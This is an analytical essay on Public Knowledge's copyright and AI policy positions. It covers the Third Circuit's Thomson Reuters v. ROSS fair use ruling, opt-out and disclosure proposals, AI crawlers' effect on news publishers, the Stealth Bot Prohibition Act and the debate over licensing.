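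A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the court opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed them and found that for 2,243 no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He had earlier left much of the case for a jury, but explained in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) that he had changed his mind.

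The brief that Public Knowledge joined, written by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), is mainly about public access to the law and barely discusses AI. It first argues that a headnote restating a court's holding is too unoriginal for copyright. For example, a Westlaw headnote for *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 libel decision, differs from the Supreme Court's sentence by only a few words, and Westlaw's rival Lexis chose the same sentence for its own headnote. The brief also invokes merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there is hardly any other way to express the idea. It then argues that if the headnotes have any protection, their factual nature should decide the fair use question in Ross's favour.

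ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists ten amicus briefs for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for news publishers, and five Hollywood studios supported Thomson Reuters. Ross also tried to support its defence by sending the appeals judges the Justice Department's statement of interest in the OpenAI cases, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States' Statement of Interest* (2026) reports. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

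The three judges sided with Thomson Reuters. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found a "creative spark" in the headnotes and held that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose to build a direct competitor. The court left open whether copyright can protect a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word, because none of the 2,243 headnotes before it did. The brief's near-verbatim *Sullivan* example was therefore a poor match for them.

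*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on AI governance, explains the court's fair use reasoning. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and had never shown them to customers. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but reasoned that both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. It called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

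The court also distinguished Google Books and *Sega*, Public Knowledge's main precedents. Google's search tool could lead readers to buy a book, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to reach the functional parts. Ross used headnotes because it was quicker than writing its questions from the free opinions, and the court wrote that, unlike necessity, "ease is not a justification for copying".

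The second factor slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were published and largely factual, but the court gave it far less weight than Public Knowledge's coalition, which wanted it to be decisive, had asked for. On the third, Ross said it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, many more than the 2,243 at issue, and the court thought even this share was more than Ross needed. The fourth favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute. The judges also noted that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms of service. They said this counted against Ross if good faith matters to fair use at all.

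Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. Her ruling also does not bind the New York court in the OpenAI cases, which is in a different circuit. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test its reasoning in other AI suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, concludes in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should concern those defendants. Authors Alliance, which had filed a brief for Ross, says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did fair use a disservice.

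The ruling against Ross damages Public Knowledge's argument. Ross's customers received only public court opinions, so the group's rule gave no reason to object to the outputs, but Ross still lost over copies it had used only for training. The court also judged the training by the product it was meant to create, an approach Public Knowledge had criticised the Copyright Office for recommending.

A developer of a general-purpose model has stronger arguments than Ross had. It can say that its model does thousands of things the training works do not, and that no free substitute exists for the variety of prose it needs. But the Third Circuit's approach would still require a judge to choose which of the model's uses to compare with the original. OpenAI, for example, sells one product that corrects customers' grammar, which has little in common with publishing a newspaper, and also answers questions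 about this morning's news, which has a great deal in common with it.

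## What Public Knowledge wants instead of stronger copyright

Public Knowledge accepts that artists and journalists could lose a good deal of work to generative AI. But it blames creators' low and unsteady incomes mainly on the companies that buy their work, so it thinks copyright is the wrong remedy.

### Few buyers, many sellers

In their 2023 comments, Garcia and Rose say that the market for creative work tends toward monopsony, in which a few buyers can set the price. They cite the 2022 ruling that stopped Penguin Random House, the largest US book publisher, from buying its rival Simon & Schuster. Creative workers, the sellers in this market, are numerous and scattered. They are more likely to be unemployed than the average worker, and they earn less.

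Garcia and Rose expect AI to help the buyers, record labels and publishers, most in the short to medium term, because they can use it to "flood an already-crowded market with low-cost alternatives". The Copyright Office later described a very similar harm as market dilution, which Public Knowledge dismissed as a fringe theory. The group evidently thinks this could happen but does not want copyright to stop it.

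Public Knowledge wants alternatives to stronger copyright partly because copyright has never given most creators a living wage. If illustrators won a right to refuse AI training, a publisher with hundreds to choose from could make them sign it away before hiring them. Garcia and Rose ask Congress to turn to competition policy, labour law and a stronger social safety net, which would also help people outside the arts who lose work to AI.

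Garcia and Rose cite the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike as an example of what workers can do. In that strike, film and television writers sought contract terms limiting how studios and writers use AI. Few other creators could do the same because, as Garcia and Rose point out, many novelists and musicians count as independent contractors and cannot bargain collectively. They would need a change in the law to gain that right, whereas novelists already have copyright, and the comments do not propose a specific change.

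### Consent, disclosure and imitation

Garcia and Rose reject an opt-in rule, under which developers would need creators' consent before training. They consider it unworkable given the number of works involved, and they object to making restriction the default. They would rather have AI companies let creators opt out, either in advance through a machine-readable flag or later by objecting. A later objection would only keep the work out of future training, because they say developers cannot remove one work's influence from a model without retraining it.

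The opt-out would be voluntary and separate from copyright. If training is lawful, they reason, ignoring an opt-out cannot be infringement. They also worry about the size of copyright damages. At the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, a developer that accidentally overlooked one million opt-outs could face a very large bill:

1,000,000 × $750 = $750 million

Garcia and Rose think this risk would in effect force developers to buy licences. They want a separate system of remedies that encourages compliance, but they do not explain who would enforce it against a company that never agreed to take part.

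They also want opt-outs to cover only AI training, so that search engines and archives can keep copying pages. But some publishers block the Internet Archive because AI companies may take articles from its stored copies. By April 2026, 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that AI companies use for training, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

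Garcia and Rose want developers to publish their full training data, mainly so that outsiders can check it for bias and privacy problems. They think this would be easier for small developers than writing reports and summaries. However, publishing a dataset of novels would make the novels themselves available for free. A list of titles would avoid that problem, but Garcia and Rose do not say whether it would be enough. They oppose requiring developers to notify copyright owners because developers may be unable to identify the owner of every work in a very large dataset.

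Public Knowledge opposes giving artists legal protection against imitations of their style. It argues that artists have always imitated one another, and that the law already forbids passing off an imitation as someone else's work. It also thinks a right in style would be too broad for courts to administer.

Garcia and Rose are more open to a new right when AI copies a person's voice or face. They broadly support a federal right for everyone because state laws vary and mostly protect people whose likeness has commercial value. They warn that much depends on whether people could transfer the right, how long it would last, and what happens when a generated face matches a stranger's by chance.

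Garcia has since opposed the NO FAKES Act, a bill to create such a right. Hogg and Garcia (2026) argue in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* that it would turn people's likenesses into property that entertainment companies could license for ten years at a time. They also expect people to abuse its takedown system to remove authentic material. Their objection is consistent with the 2023 warning about transfers, but it means Public Knowledge supports a right in principle while opposing a leading bill to create it.

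### What AI costs news publishers

For years, news publishers let search engines copy their pages, and the search engines sent them readers in return. In Part 1 of its 2025 series, Public Knowledge explains how AI answers have upset this exchange. Google users who see an AI summary are half as likely to click to another website, and they click a link in the summary itself only 1 percent of the time. Over eight weeks in 2025, Google referrals to 19 digital publishers fell by a median of 10 percent from the year before, and by 7 percent for news brands. Google said its total click volume was stable.

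Publishers also pay to serve crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI companies for access, found that AI traffic to its customers' sites grew 87 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. AI services supplied only 0.04 percent of those sites' outside referrals. Public Knowledge acknowledges that publishers have a political reason to publicise such losses, but points out that AI companies have not released data to refute them.

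In the same quarter, retrieval bots overtook training bots on TollBit's network for the first time. This gives Public Knowledge a good practical argument against focusing on training, since a training licence would not pay for retrieval, the faster-growing part of the traffic. The shift also makes it more important for the group to say when retrieval is fair use.

Newer evidence suggests that relations have not improved. In October 2026, Lisa Macpherson of Public Knowledge and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes free licences for sharing creative work, published *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*. The article cites a TollBit report on the second half of 2025, which found that 30 percent of web scrapes violated robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should leave alone. According to Digiday's *Media Briefing* on first-quarter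 2026 earnings, the head of the magazine publisher People Inc. said that the company's Google search traffic had declined and would probably keep declining.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir blame both AI companies and publishers for making information harder to reach. AI companies sign exclusive deals and ignore websites' instructions, while publishers respond with blocking, lawsuits and licences. The article also criticises AI companies for lobbying against data transparency laws.

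### Five ways to help publishers

In Part 2 of the series, Public Knowledge listed five approaches that might support publishers without closing off the web. It admitted that all of them had risks and needed more study, though it was often vague about the risks.

Preference signals are machine-readable statements of how others may use a website's content. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a common format for them. Creative Commons proposed a set of signals for publishers that want to allow AI use on certain terms, such as giving something back to the people who shared the work. Public Knowledge admits that scrapers often ignore signals and suggests that policy might strengthen them. Several newer signals have had little uptake, according to Macpherson and Tumadóttir. By May 2026, Creative Commons was also looking for developers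 and experts on attribution standards to work with (*From Signals to Infrastructure*, 2026).

In a data cooperative, publishers pool their material and decide together who may use it and at what price. Public Knowledge thinks this could help small publishers that AI companies would otherwise overlook. It names no drawbacks, but there are at least two. A cooperative has little bargaining power if developers can lawfully take its members' articles from the open web. Competitors that set a price together may also break antitrust law, and Public Knowledge opposed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have given publishers an exemption.

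The group also suggested a law requiring every crawler to carry a unique identifier, so that publishers could see who was visiting and decide how to respond. Public Knowledge much preferred this to commercial services that block crawlers, because it would keep the web more open and give less power to middlemen such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web.

Congress is now considering a bill along these lines, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which three House members introduced on 23 July 2026. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) explains that the bill would ban hidden bots that are likely to burden a website's technical or commercial operation, and stop bots used for generative AI from posing as human visitors. A Senate version followed on 18 November with the support of 131 organisations, according to News/Media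 Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026).

Some of Public Knowledge's usual allies oppose the bill. *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots* (Daly and Noble, 2026) sets out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections. *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that used automated collection to examine more than 31,000 financial disclosures by government officials. A reporter investigating a company may not want the newspaper's name to appear in that company's records.

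The same objection applies to Public Knowledge's own proposal, which had no stated exception for journalists. The group now seems more cautious. Werdmuller (2026), in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, writes that the October article defends scraping in the public interest and rejects bot limits that ignore the public's needs. It is unclear whether Public Knowledge thinks the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act ignores those needs.

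Extended collective licensing would let one organisation license all works of a certain class. If the class were local news, the organisation would negotiate a price with an AI company and pay every local newspaper, including those that had never joined. A newspaper that wanted its own deal could opt out. The government would supervise the system but not set the price. Under the voluntary version Public Knowledge describes, participating AI companies could receive protection from lawsuits.

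The group warns of "significant hazards" but leaves them for later research. One hazard is that a small publisher could miss the notice and be bound by terms it never saw. Ordinary collective licences avoid that problem but reach fewer publishers. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reports that a British non-profit launched a collective licence for AI in March 2026 that is open to publishers of all sizes. Digiday reports that the News/Media Alliance wants a collective deal for its US members that would cover retrieval.

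Public Knowledge's last proposal is legal protection for universities, libraries, non-profit auditors and open-source developers, who could not afford the licences that large companies buy. The European Union lets research organisations mine works for data even if the owners have opted out of commercial use. Public Knowledge likes the idea but says that many organisations there are unsure whether the exception covers them, and that the legal risk deters them. If an American exception were too broad, a company could have a university train a model and then sell the model.

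### Three bills in Congress

In September 2025 Public Knowledge opposed three bills that were then in committee:

- The COPIED Act is meant to help people recognise AI-generated or altered material. It would also forbid anyone to train AI on a copyrighted work, or use AI to make new works from it, without permission if the work carries information about its origin. Public Knowledge thinks this would give owners too much control over new expression.
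- The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on their works. The group fears thousands of nuisance lawsuits over lawful training.
- The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would require opt-in consent for the use of copyrighted works. Public Knowledge says it would make the United States the most restrictive place in the world to develop AI.

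It is unclear how far any of the three bills has advanced since. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content* reports the introduction of a House bill on subpoenas for training records, which appears to be a companion to the TRAIN Act. In February 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis proposed the CLEAR Act, a separate transparency bill that the Copyright Alliance (2026) welcomed as urgently needed.

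Public Knowledge's opposition to the TRAIN Act is hard to reconcile with its support for disclosure. If developers published all their training data, as Garcia and Rose want, copyright owners could look up their works without a subpoena. That would make nuisance lawsuits easier to bring, so the group's main objection to the bill applies at least as strongly to its own proposal.

There are better reasons to prefer publication. A developer would publish its data once instead of answering thousands of separate demands, and both researchers and copyright owners could use the information. So Public Knowledge could reasonably ask Congress to replace the subpoenas with a general duty to disclose. Hogg and Garcia suggest something similar when they call for "scalable transparency," but they give no details.

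The group has also argued that crawler identification would make the TRAIN Act's subpoenas unnecessary for publishers. This is only partly true, because an identifier shows which bot visited a website but not whether the developer used the page for training. Crawler identification also would not have helped the authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books, because the company did not need to visit their websites to get the books.

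### Should Congress require licences?

Publishers say AI companies take their articles, sometimes from behind paywalls, and use them to build competing products. At a Senate hearing in 2024, representatives of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, broadcasters and the News/Media Alliance asked for licensing, if necessary through a new law. One witness said that if Congress declared unlicensed training and outputs unfair, "the free market will take care of the rest", as it had in music, film and sport. Publishers could then refuse access and negotiate a price, and new organisations would handle the paperwork.

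Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) gives a reason to act soon, warning that the prices and deal structures companies are setting now will be hard to change later. There are many publishers, but AI companies are "a handful of players with endless resources", as one interviewee told the Reuters Institute.

Hogg and Garcia reply that compulsory payment would favour the largest firms on both sides. Media companies with huge catalogues would have the most to sell, and only the richest AI companies could afford to buy. OpenAI's deal with just one publisher, News Corp, is worth $250 million over five years, far more than a university laboratory could afford.

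Public Knowledge's argument is persuasive about developers but weaker about publishers, because the voluntary licensing market already favours the largest publishers. Another Reuters Institute interviewee said OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the biggest publisher. A law could also exempt small developers or tie fees to revenue. Public Knowledge's own proposal to protect public-interest developers is an example of how Congress might reduce the harm the group fears.

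The group does not oppose licensing deals between AI companies and publishers. It reports that they had made more than 100 by February 2025, covering over 700 news brands, and it wants smaller publishers to benefit too. This is compatible with its claim that training needs no licence, because a deal can give AI companies other things, such as paywalled archives, current articles, permission to display text or freedom from lawsuits.

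But Public Knowledge also says these deals undermine the claim that licensing is too cumbersome. Copyright owners could quote that statement against the group's 2023 argument that an opt-in system is unworkable. The group could answer that 700 news brands are much easier to find than the owners of billions of images. Owners could also cite the deals as evidence of a market that unlicensed training harms, though judges have disagreed about whether lost licence fees count as harm.

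If Public Knowledge won its argument in court, AI companies would still have reason to pay for an archive behind a paywall or a direct feed of breaking news. They would have much less reason to pay to train on articles that anyone can read for free, so a local newspaper without a paywall could join a collective licence and still earn very little.
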